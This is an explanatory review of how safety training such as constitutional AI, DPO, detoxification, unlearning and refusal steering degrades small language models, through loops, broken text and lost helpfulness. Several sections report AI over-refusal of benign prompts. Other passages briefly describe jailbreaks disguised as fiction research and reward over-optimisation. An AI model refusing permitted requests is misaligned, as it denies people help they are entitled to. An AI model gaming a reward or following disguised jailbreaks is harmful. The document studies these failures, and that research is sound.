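The first stage started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. After it answered one, Bai and colleagues asked it to point out what was harmful in its answer and then to rewrite the answer without those parts. They ran four rounds of this per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to the prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 730,000 revisions, mixing in about 270,000 answers to ordinary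 requests to keep it helpful.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then continued as in RLHF.

Rewriting can make answers less helpful even when it goes well. With each round of revision, the answers scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness on reward models trained on human judgements. A model trained to imitate revised answers may therefore become less helpful without producing any broken text.

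### Zhang's version for Llama 3

Zhang adapted the method in six steps:

1. Train the pretrained Llama 3 on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. The resulting model is also the baseline in the tests.
2. Ask this model provocative questions from an Anthropic dataset. One asked which bank robbers had been most effective at getting away with it, and the model began a list with John Dillinger.
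3. Pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer. In the example, it found nothing offensive but thought that the question glorified criminals.
4. Ask the model to rewrite the answer. The new version stressed how serious robbery is.
5. Use SFT to train on 10,000 of these questions, each paired with its final rewritten answer.
6. Have the trained model answer each question twice, let GPT-4o choose the less harmful answer, and use about 5,000 of the resulting pairs for DPO.

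GPT-4o's choice in the bank-robber example shows that such preferences can teach a model to give evasive replies with false excuses. GPT-4o chose an answer with an apology and a claim that the question would take an immense amount of research. The rejected answer explained that robbery has serious consequences and that past successes are no reason to admire it. The question is also nearly harmless, since famous robberies are public record.

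One example isn't enough to tell how often this happened. But Zhang does not mention including ordinary questions with helpful answers in either safety stage, while Bai and colleagues used helpfulness data in both. Gupta and colleagues' Hard set also lacked ordinary questions with helpful answers, and it made their 8-billion-parameter model refuse 32% of plain benign prompts. Zhang did not measure over-refusal.

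### A larger loss on follow-up questions

The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, the share of its harmful requests that the model complied with, fell from 71% to 42%. Zhang doesn't say how the study decided whether an attack had succeeded.

Zhang measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up that builds on the first answer. A strong language model grades every answer from 1 to 10.

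| Part of MT-Bench | Baseline | After constitutional AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 6.84 | 6.63 | −3.2% |
| Follow-up | 5.28 | 4.28 | −18.9% |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.46 | −9.8% |

Almost all the loss came from the follow-ups. If individual answers' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a gap of 0.2 between two averages over 80 questions could easily be chance, while a gap of 1.0 probably isn't.

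Zhang attributes the lower average to the model declining some toxic questions. Such refusals can't explain much of the drop, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, maths and coding. The model may have refused some of these tasks, answered them less well or produced broken text.

The repeated goodbyes could explain why the follow-up answers worsened more than the first answers. The model's input for the second answer includes its first, so a long loop at the end of the first answer would separate the rest of that answer from the new question. Alternatively, training on single questions and answers may have weakened the model's ability to hold a conversation. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by deleting the loops from the first answers before asking the follow-ups.

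### Repeated goodbyes and repeated emojis

In the example Zhang printed, the model offers to answer further questions, wishes the user a great day, adds a typed smiley and then repeats the sequence. The wording varies slightly at first, with "questions" changing to "inquiries" and back.

Zhang calls this model collapse but doesn't report how many answers ended this way. If very few did, the model had an occasional fault and had not collapsed in the sense used here.

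Zhang attributes the collapse to repeated emojis in many of the rewritten answers in the SFT data. The 8-billion-parameter model supposedly learned this pattern too well and began repeating whole sentences. Zhang adds that small models have difficulty telling emojis from meaningful text, and that the 52-billion-parameter model in the original work was probably large enough to avoid the problem.

This is partly plausible, because SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, including their faults, and small models do produce untidy revisions. *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The revisions sometimes began with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". The company advises cleaning the answers or putting worked examples in the prompt, especially for small models.

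The evidence that the repeated emojis led to repeated sentences is weaker. Zhang doesn't say what share of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and did not train a second model on the same data without them. Zhang also doesn't report how often the baseline or the model after SFT produced loops. Zhang saw the loops in the final model, so they could have come from the emojis or from DPO, or have started before any safety training.

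A later paper makes the third possibility worth considering. In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), Zhang described removing looping sentences and unfinished fragments, as well as emojis, from the training text. If the revisions already contained looping sentences, the final model may have copied them. The baseline model wrote those revisions before any safety training, so the fault may have begun in that model and been passed on through safety training.

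The comparison with the 52-billion-parameter model was uncontrolled. Bai and colleagues used a different base model, far more data, worked examples in the prompts, human judgements of helpfulness and reinforcement learning with a reward model, any of which could have prevented loops. Large models can also overlearn a polite formula. When the larger model was trained for too long, it told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts, though it did not repeat the phrase endlessly.

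### A model that never learned to stop

Another possible cause is that the model had not learned to produce its stop token. This is an inference from the published example, and neither of Zhang's papers tests it.

The repeated text is what a chatbot writes at the end of an answer. If the model writes a goodbye but no stop token, generation continues, and another goodbye is likely to follow. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. In the later paper, Zhang describes the loops as running until the generation limit, which is what a missing stop token would cause. A missing stop token is also consistent with the small loss on first questions, because the answer before the repeated goodbyes can still be good.

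This doesn't rule out copying. Revisions that the software cut off at a length limit have no natural ending, and a model trained on many of them would have fewer examples of when to stop. A loop can also start for some other reason and make the stop token so unlikely that the model never generates it.

Zhang could test this on the existing models with little compute by measuring the probability of the stop token just after the first goodbye. If that probability is high in the baseline and close to zero in the final model, the later training damaged the model's ability to stop. If it is close to zero in both, the fault came from the first round of instruction tuning or from the software settings. Zhang could also cut each answer after the first goodbye and grade it again to measure how much of the lost helpfulness came from the loops.

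### Cleaning the data

In the follow-up, Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to clean the rewritten answers before SFT, and then to clean both answers in every pair before GPT-4o chose between them. Zhang included the second cleaning because a model trained on clean text can still write loops, which DPO might then reinforce.

GPT-4o-mini had to keep only one copy of a repeated sentence or goodbye, remove emojis and stray foreign characters, and delete an unfinished last sentence. It was not allowed to add content or make an answer more or less compliant, because those edits could have changed the safety training itself.

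Zhang then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 again. The SFT loss fell smoothly from 2.06 to 1.73. The table shows how DPO progressed. Each answer's reward is its shift $\Delta$ multiplied by $\beta$, which is 0.1 here.

| Measure during DPO | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of preferred answers | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Reward of rejected answers | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 32% | 68% |
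| Entropy (spread of the token probabilities) | 1.20 | 1.14 |

Both the preferred and rejected answers became more likely, which rules out the failure in which DPO makes both less likely. A reward of 0.469 means that the average preferred answer became about 100 times as likely as before, and a reward of 0.093 means that the average rejected answer became about 2.5 times as likely.

The rise in correctly ranked pairs overstates the model's improvement. At the first step, the model is identical to its reference, so every pair is a tie. DPO software commonly counts ties as errors, which would explain why the early figure is below the 50% expected from guessing.

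None of the curves can show whether the model still loops, because during DPO the model only assigns probabilities to supplied answers and never writes its own. Zhang takes the modest fall in entropy as a sign that there was no collapse, but entropy was also measured on those answers. The original run, which ended in loops, also seems to have had good curves for a while, since Zhang writes that the new ones match "the healthy portion" of the old figure.

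Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, show how little such curves can reveal. They used DPO to teach a 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. The model ranked almost 100% of the training pairs correctly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and complied with all four of the training prompts they tried. They point out that ranking two complete answers differs from choosing the first word of a new one.

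Zhang had prepared tests covering MT-Bench, attack success rate, rep-n and a tail-loop rate, but had not run them, so the remedy is unproven. Even good results would leave the cause uncertain, because the new run used almost 10,000 preference pairs, about twice as many as the original. Zhang had planned to compare several kinds of cleaning with no cleaning. Testing the explanation requires the version without cleaning as a control, with all other training settings identical.

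### Similar training without reported loops

Two other projects applied constitutional AI to models of nearly the same size and reported no loops. Hugging Face started with the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral and trained it on a large set of general conversations, with and without revised answers to harmful prompts. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a course project, started with a chat version of the same size. It focused on choosing principles to suit each prompt, but the table shows its result for the usual method, which picks principles at random.

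| | Zhang | Hugging Face | *Contextual Constitutional AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
| General data in the safety stages | None described | Yes | Yes |
| Answers compared in DPO | Two new answers | Original and revised | Original and revised |
| MT-Bench before | 6.05 | About 6.25 | 6.62 |
| MT-Bench after | 5.46 | About 6.38 (after SFT) | 6.01 |
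| Loops reported | Yes | No | No |

Hugging Face's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the safety data, because both versions started from the same model and trained on the same general conversations. Adding revised answers raised the score slightly. Hugging Face suggests that the new model learned some helpfulness from the strong chat model that wrote the revisions. Scores after DPO varied more, but Hugging Face found no sign of a significant loss. The model trained with constitutional AI avoided harmful answers on all ten harmful prompts, while the version without it avoided them on five.

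These results show that a loss isn't inevitable for models within the 8-billion-parameter limit, at least for those with 7 billion. They don't prove that general data prevents loops, since the projects also differed in the base model, the revisions and the preference pairs. Neither project reported a repetition rate, so a few loops could have gone unnoticed.

The course project's model lost 9.3% of its MT-Bench score, almost as much as Zhang's model, but the project reported no loops. The lower average for Zhang's model is therefore poor evidence of collapse. In the course project, SFT alone lowered the score from 6.62 to 5.58, and DPO then raised it to 6.01. Zhang gives no score between the two stages, so it is unclear whether that model's score also fell after SFT and partly recovered after DPO.

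The model card for Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* also shows how hard it is to judge a model by its training figures. The model ranked 67% of preference pairs correctly, almost the same share as in Zhang's follow-up. But both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training, the opposite of what happened in Zhang's run.

The quality of the revisions also depends on the model that writes them. *Constitutional AI* reports that asking a model to critique its response before revising it improved the revisions of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tried the same steps on several small models and found that only the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 consistently turned blunt refusals into polite explanations. The same steps may produce clean training data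 with one 8-billion-parameter model but not with another.

### GPT-2 and the arithmetic it may never have known

In *Project Spillover* (2026), Raj used LoRA to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to refuse harmful queries. Raj reports that the model refused 100% of them but lost basic arithmetic and coding abilities, and calls the result a "digital lobotomy".

The published abstract gives no scores for GPT-2 before this training, so a reader can't tell whether the model lost an ability or never had it. It also doesn't specify which version of GPT-2 Raj used, and the versions range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

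Newer models of similar size give reason for doubt. Menezes and colleagues tested six models with 460 million to 2.4 billion parameters on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench. On maths and coding, five of them scored between 1.00 and 1.33 on a scale that starts at 1, which leaves almost no room for a drop after safety training. One of these five was the researchers' own 1.72-billion-parameter model before safety training. The sixth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, scored 5.17 on both. The researchers attribute this to its far larger pretraining budget.

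GPT-2 may still have been able to do some very easy sums, and Raj may have tested only those. Even then, a wrong or missing answer after the training would not prove that the model had lost the ability. A model that refuses every harmful query may also over-refuse, declining even to add 2 and 3. Raj could check whether the ability remained by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, or by starting the reply with "The answer is" and letting the model continue.

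Removing the matrices that LoRA added would restore the old model completely, so the word "lobotomy" is also misleading in suggesting permanent damage. Raj's result may well show that crude refusal training can make a tiny model useless, but the abstract doesn't establish which kind of damage occurred.

### Empty replies, stock refusals and a number puzzle

*LLM Safety Alignment*, by the Hugging Face user LickyArc, reports two more failures. LickyArc trained eight versions of GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million parameters) to give safe answers, four with DPO and four with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. One of the PPO versions ended up producing only empty replies.

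LickyArc attributes the collapse to the reward model. The reward model ranked 99.8% of its training pairs correctly, but its scores then levelled off and gave PPO no direction for improvement. No experiment tested this explanation. The DPO versions did better on every measure, so the training method seems to have mattered as well as model size.

LickyArc also used PPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One version had the best safety scores in the study, with a 98% refusal rate and almost no unsafe answers. But it gave only 35 different replies to 550 prompts, and its ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones was close to chance. LickyArc calls this mode collapse, which means a model gives the same few answers to everything. If those answers are fluent refusals, "over-refusal" is a better description of the damage.

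A word-counting program could tell the preferred answers in LickyArc's data from the rejected ones with 99.5% accuracy. The reward model may therefore have learned to recognise stock phrases, which would explain why PPO produced so many of them. A second run with a different KL setting avoided the collapse, although the model still over-optimised for the reward. LickyArc trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

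One case shows that the penalty for moving away from the starting model can matter. *Jailbreak Patching with SOO-Style Conceptual Fusion* describes an attempt to protect a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model from jailbreaks disguised as a novelist's research. The training pushed the model's internal activations for a disguised request towards those for the same request undisguised, which the model usually refused.

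When trained on that goal alone, the model soon treated every request as a task of finding the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3. Adding a KL penalty for changing its replies to undisguised requests solved the problem. With a suitable penalty, refusals of the disguised requests rose from around 20% to almost 90%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts did not increase. The same small model could therefore learn the safety behaviour without collapsing, which makes the missing penalty a more convincing explanation of the failure than the model's size.

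### Broken text without safety data

Small models can also break when the training has nothing to do with safety. In a Stanford course project, supervised fine-tuning on general instructions damaged the 500-million-parameter Qwen 2.5. When a user mentioned wanting to buy a house in Lisbon or London, the model greeted the user, then wrote "Confidence: 95%" again and again.

The usual scores showed little sign of the problem. Perplexity on reference answers rose only from 19.8 to 21.3, and word overlap with those answers improved slightly. A judge that compared complete answers was more sensitive to the problem, preferring the trained model's answer to that of Qwen's own chat version in only 43.8% of cases.

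The project then added a penalty for answers longer than the examples, and the win rate rose to 54.9%. The model now gave a short, vague but readable answer to the house question. The student also began stopping training earlier, once the model no longer improved on new data, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Either change could help a model that has trouble ending its answers.

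Further training with DPO, again on general preferences, raised the win rate to 59.3%. The model now answered the house question with a sensible comparison of costs, jobs and lifestyle. Both this round of fine-tuning and the one that produced loops were done at 500 million parameters, and neither included safety examples.

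## Detoxification, unlearning and activation steering

Some safety methods try to stop a model from writing harmful text without relying mainly on teaching it to refuse. Detoxification makes abusive language less likely, unlearning uses examples of harmful answers to train the model not to give them, and activation steering changes the model's internal activity as it runs.

For some of these methods, broken text is an acceptable answer to a harmful prompt. A blank reply to a question about bomb-making means the method worked as designed, but a blank reply to a question about passing an exam is an unintended effect on a benign prompt. A single rate of broken text across all prompts would combine the intended and unintended cases.

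### Detoxification in the GPT-2 era

Early models such as GPT-2 simply continued the text they were given, sometimes with abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared four ways of preventing this in GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million parameters):

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on non-toxic comments so that it forgets toxic language.
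- PPLM trains a classifier to recognise toxicity from the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. As the model writes, PPLM adjusts those states in the direction the classifier rates as less toxic.
- GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to change the probability of each possible next token.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

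GeDi's rule shows how a shift in word probabilities can damage ordinary text:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x_t) \propto p(x_t)\, q(x_t)^{\omega}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the original probability of a token, $q(x_t)$ is the estimated chance that the text is non-toxic if that token comes next, and $\omega$ sets how strongly $q$ counts. Suppose a common word has $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, and an odd one that barely fits the sentence has $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.99$. With $\omega = 1$, the common word is about 400 times as likely as the odd one. With $\omega = 30$, GeDi's default, the odd word becomes slightly more likely than the common one.

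Xu and colleagues measured each detoxified model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts a text) on existing tweets. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. The strongest GeDi setting raised that ratio to almost 400.

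The researchers traced the gap to the training labels. Annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so the methods learned to avoid the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse. Some of the overall increase probably came from the mismatch between the training data, which was news-site comments, and the test data, which was tweets.

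Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. They rated every method except DAPT as less fluent, and more than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. GeDi continued one prompt in African-American English with the degenerate text "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed toxic documents before pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, and its accuracy on the Lambada test fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much of the decline came from having less text.

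Human raters judged the detoxified models' continuations about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4%. Both results can be true, because a model can write clear, grammatical sentences while knowing less about some subjects. The filtered models' performance fell more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and among ethnic groups it fell most on text about Hispanic Americans.

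### A newer test on a 1-billion-parameter model

Later detoxification methods often act while the model runs. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for example, adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's words, without changing the model's weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used activation steering, adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 30 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens.

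They suspected that a model needs toxic training text to form a clear internal representation of toxicity, which would be easier to suppress without affecting anything else. To test this, they pretrained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The table compares the version trained without 4chan data with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on continuations of Toxigen prompts. Perplexity is measured on ordinary web text and calculated here from the published losses.

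| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: perplexity | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 13.5 | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 17.3 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 25.3 |

Weak steering of the model whose training data included 4chan worked better than strong steering of the clean model and raised perplexity much less, which supports the idea. But perplexity rose steeply with steering strength. Going from medium to strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity by less than 6 points and raised its perplexity by 8. Strong steering also raised perplexity more in that model than in the clean one, so the clearer representation did not reduce the damage to ordinary text at every strength.

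The same paper reports that SFT and DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers) left toxicity at about 39 in the clean model. The comparison is weak because both methods used general instruction or preference data instead of data about toxicity. The perplexities come from predicting existing text, so they don't measure how often the steered models would repeat themselves or ramble when writing their own.

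### Why gradient ascent can destroy a model

Unlearning aims to remove the effect of certain training examples. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Instead of making a good answer more likely, it makes a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ less likely by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

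The average runs over the forget set, $D_{\text{forget}}$, which contains the harmful examples. This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can always reduce it further. If the probability of a harmful answer falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, no user will notice, but the loss improves from −13.8 to −27.6.

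The push doesn't weaken either. A model calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits. For a token with probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Ordinary training raises a token's probability $p$, so the slope shrinks towards 0 as the model learns the token, whereas gradient ascent lowers $p$ and the slope grows towards 1. Gradient ascent therefore has the strongest effect on tokens that the model has already stopped producing. The loss also doesn't specify what should replace those tokens, and training keeps changing weights that the model also uses for ordinary answers.

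### Unlearning harmful answers in OPT

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with gradient ascent on harmful question-and-answer pairs. After about 200 small batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it gave nonsense, even to harmless questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer:" over and over.

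Nonsense on the harmful questions was acceptable to Yao and colleagues. They assumed that a developer has examples of bad answers but none of good ones, so the most the training can do is stop the bad ones. To keep the nonsense away from other prompts, they added two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \epsilon_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \epsilon_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}$$

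$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ applies gradient ascent. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated but grammatical text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}$ penalises any change in the model's probabilities on ordinary questions, measured by the KL divergence from the original model. The weights $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ balance the three terms. The researchers report that the KL penalty preserved ordinary answers better than continuing to train on good ones.

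The table shows results on 200 new harmful prompts and 200 normal ones. "Unique tokens" is the share of distinct tokens in a reply, so a low value means heavy repetition. A reward model scored the answers to normal prompts, with higher scores being better.

| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Unique tokens, harmful prompts | Reward, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
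| OPT-1.3B | Ascent and KL penalty | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | The same plus random answers | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 0.81 | −3.61 |
| OPT-2.7B | Ascent and KL penalty | 4% | 0.27 | −3.28 |
| OPT-2.7B | The same plus random answers | 4% | 0.22 | −2.96 |

The penalty seems to have worked on average. The models mostly produced blank space or repeated characters on harmful prompts, while the reward on normal prompts changed little or improved. But an average reward can rise despite a few failures, and the researchers measured repetition only on the harmful prompts. Their published samples show some nonsense on normal prompts too. With all three terms in place, OPT-1.3B gave a blank reply when asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive in real life, and OPT-2.7B answered a question about coffee drinking with the single letter "I".

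The split between harmful and normal prompts was also rough. The harmful test set included a question about how to be sure of passing a college final. OPT-1.3B with the KL penalty gave a blank reply, which counted as a success even though it would not help a student who asked.

The normal test questions and the questions for the KL penalty both came from the TruthfulQA dataset. Yao and colleagues warn that if the harmful and normal data differ in format, the model can learn to decide what to write from the format alone. They avoided this by matching the formats, but a model that still answers short factual questions as it did before may have lost its ability to write an email or hold a conversation.

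They expected large language models to tolerate gradient ascent because they have huge capacity. By that reasoning, smaller models should be harmed more, but these results don't show that. After training with gradient ascent and the KL penalty, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's reward fell from −3.34 to −4.25, a larger drop than for either OPT model. Llama 2's training also used LoRA and a much higher learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

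The method also worked when Yao and colleagues replaced the random answers with "I can't assist it". OPT-1.3B then gave harmful replies to 3% of the new harmful prompts, and its reward on normal prompts was −3.26. This version is close to ordinary refusal training with gradient ascent added.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, changed the forgetting loss itself. Their method, NPO, takes the DPO loss and removes the preferred answer:

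$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

As the unwanted answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio approaches zero and so does the loss. It can't go any lower. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight for each example:

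$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Before training, the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before training, and to 0.02 once its probability has fallen by that factor again. The update therefore weakens on answers the model has already forgotten. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reverts to gradient ascent, so too small a $\beta$ can undo the fix.

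For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The weights therefore drift far more slowly under NPO, which gives a developer more time to stop training.

The researchers tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which they first taught facts about 200 invented authors and then trained to forget some of them. Gradient ascent soon drove the model's score on everything else to zero and left it writing gibberish. NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors produced fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions. The ordinary training also improved forgetting, up to a point.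 The researchers suspect it preserved sentence structure, so the model could lose the facts without losing the ability to write.

DPO and training the model to say "I don't know" failed in a way closer to over-refusal, since the resulting models also said "I don't know" to common-sense questions. None of the content was harmful, so the experiment shows how the loss behaves but not how well it makes a model safe. It also provides little evidence about models with 1 billion parameters.

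### Scrambling the model's internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, targets hidden states instead of word probabilities. The researchers pick one layer and draw a random vector $u$. Training pushes the hidden state of every token in hazardous text towards that vector and keeps the states for benign text where they were:

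$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\big[\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\|^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the hidden states for token $t$ before and after training, $c$ sets the size of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the forgetting. On a hazardous topic, the later layers receive a signal unrelated to the text, so the model is expected to produce nonsense. The second term has to prevent this on neighbouring topics, because a student's question about how vaccines work shares much of its vocabulary with a question about making a pathogen more dangerous.

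The first term of RMU's loss, unlike that of gradient ascent, has a minimum, which training reaches when the hidden state equals $c\,u$. Once there, the term causes no further damage to the model. Whether the damage stays limited to the hazardous topics depends mostly on how well the benign text covers what users will ask.

Researchers usually test this with multiple-choice questions, using WMDP for hazardous knowledge and MMLU for general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used both on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Zephyr (7 billion), with particular attention to MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its method restricts weight changes to directions meant to spare general ability. On both models, it led to lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU. This suggests that at least some of the harm RMU does to performance on neighbouring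 subjects is avoidable at 1.3 billion parameters. However, multiple-choice scores can't show whether a model writes broken text when answering benign questions.

### Forgetting compared with refusing

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on chat versions of Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The methods all used the same 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and the same 1,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the baseline on only the ordinary conversations, which makes it close to a matched control.

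Circuit Breaker, like RMU, changes the model's hidden states for harmful answers. It makes them point in a direction unrelated to their original one, whereas RMU pushes them toward a random target. Safe Unlearning combines an NPO-style loss on harmful answers with SFT on refusals and ordinary conversations.

"Harmful-answer perplexity" in the table is the trained model's perplexity on harmful answers that another model wrote. The goal is a high value, which means the trained model has become very unlikely to write those answers. It doesn't measure the quality of the trained model's own text.

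| Training | Mistral: harmful-answer perplexity | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Llama: harmful-answer perplexity | Llama: MT-Bench | Llama: XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 2.0 | 5.53 | 2.8% | 1.8 | 6.74 | 4.0% |
| SFT on refusals | 2.1 | 5.53 | 5.6% | 1.8 | 6.76 | 4.4% |
| DPO with a small $\beta$ | 20 million | 5.74 | 24.4% | 1.4 million | 6.95 | 35.6% |
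| RMU | 9,950 | 6.16 | 2.0% | 31,500 | 6.63 | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 21,300 | 6.18 | 10.0% | 1.95 million | 6.79 | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 860,000 | 5.55 | 7.2% | 1.73 million | 6.78 | 29.6% |

SFT on refusals barely changed the probability of the harmful answers. It taught the models to recognise harmful questions, but a jailbreak that disguised the question could still get an answer. With hand-written jailbreaks and harmful questions that were not in the training data, the attack success rate against Llama was 67.8% for the baseline, 54.3% after SFT and 0.8% after Safe Unlearning.

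There is little sign that nonsense spread to ordinary tasks. MT-Bench uses a judge that reads whole answers, so nonsense should have lowered the scores, but none fell by more than about 0.1 points. MMLU scores stayed within 1.6 points of the baseline. For Mistral, RMU and Circuit Breaker beat the baseline on MT-Bench. Zhang, Yang and colleagues think this is because these two methods train only parts of the model, while the baseline's training changed all of its weights and may have done some harm.

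They also wrote 100 harmless questions close to the material the models had unlearned. For a model that had unlearned how to poison a city's water supply, one such question would be how the supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%. This is the most direct test of leakage in any of these studies, but they ran it only on Safe Unlearning, which trains the model to refuse harmful questions. They did not run it on RMU, which is more likely to produce nonsense.

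The clearer side effect was over-refusal. Llama refused 29.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after Safe Unlearning but only 4.4% after SFT on the same refusals and conversations, so most of the increase seems to come from the forgetting loss. This may be because the model also unlearned how harmful answers begin. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of opening with "Here" fell almost to zero on a harmful request but stayed at about 93% on a question about business etiquette in Japan. The probability could also drop on a harmless prompt that looks harmful, leaving a refusal as the most likely opening.

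### Steering towards refusal

Activation steering can also push a model towards refusing. A common recipe records the hidden states at one layer for many harmful and many harmless prompts, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a refusal direction $r$, which the software adds to the hidden state $h$ as the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

The strength $\alpha$ can be changed at any time because steering leaves the weights unchanged. But plain steering adds the same vector to the model's activations for every prompt, harmless or not. Fine-tuning can teach a model to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently, whereas plain steering relies on the activations for a harmless prompt being far enough from refusal that the model still answers after the vector is added.

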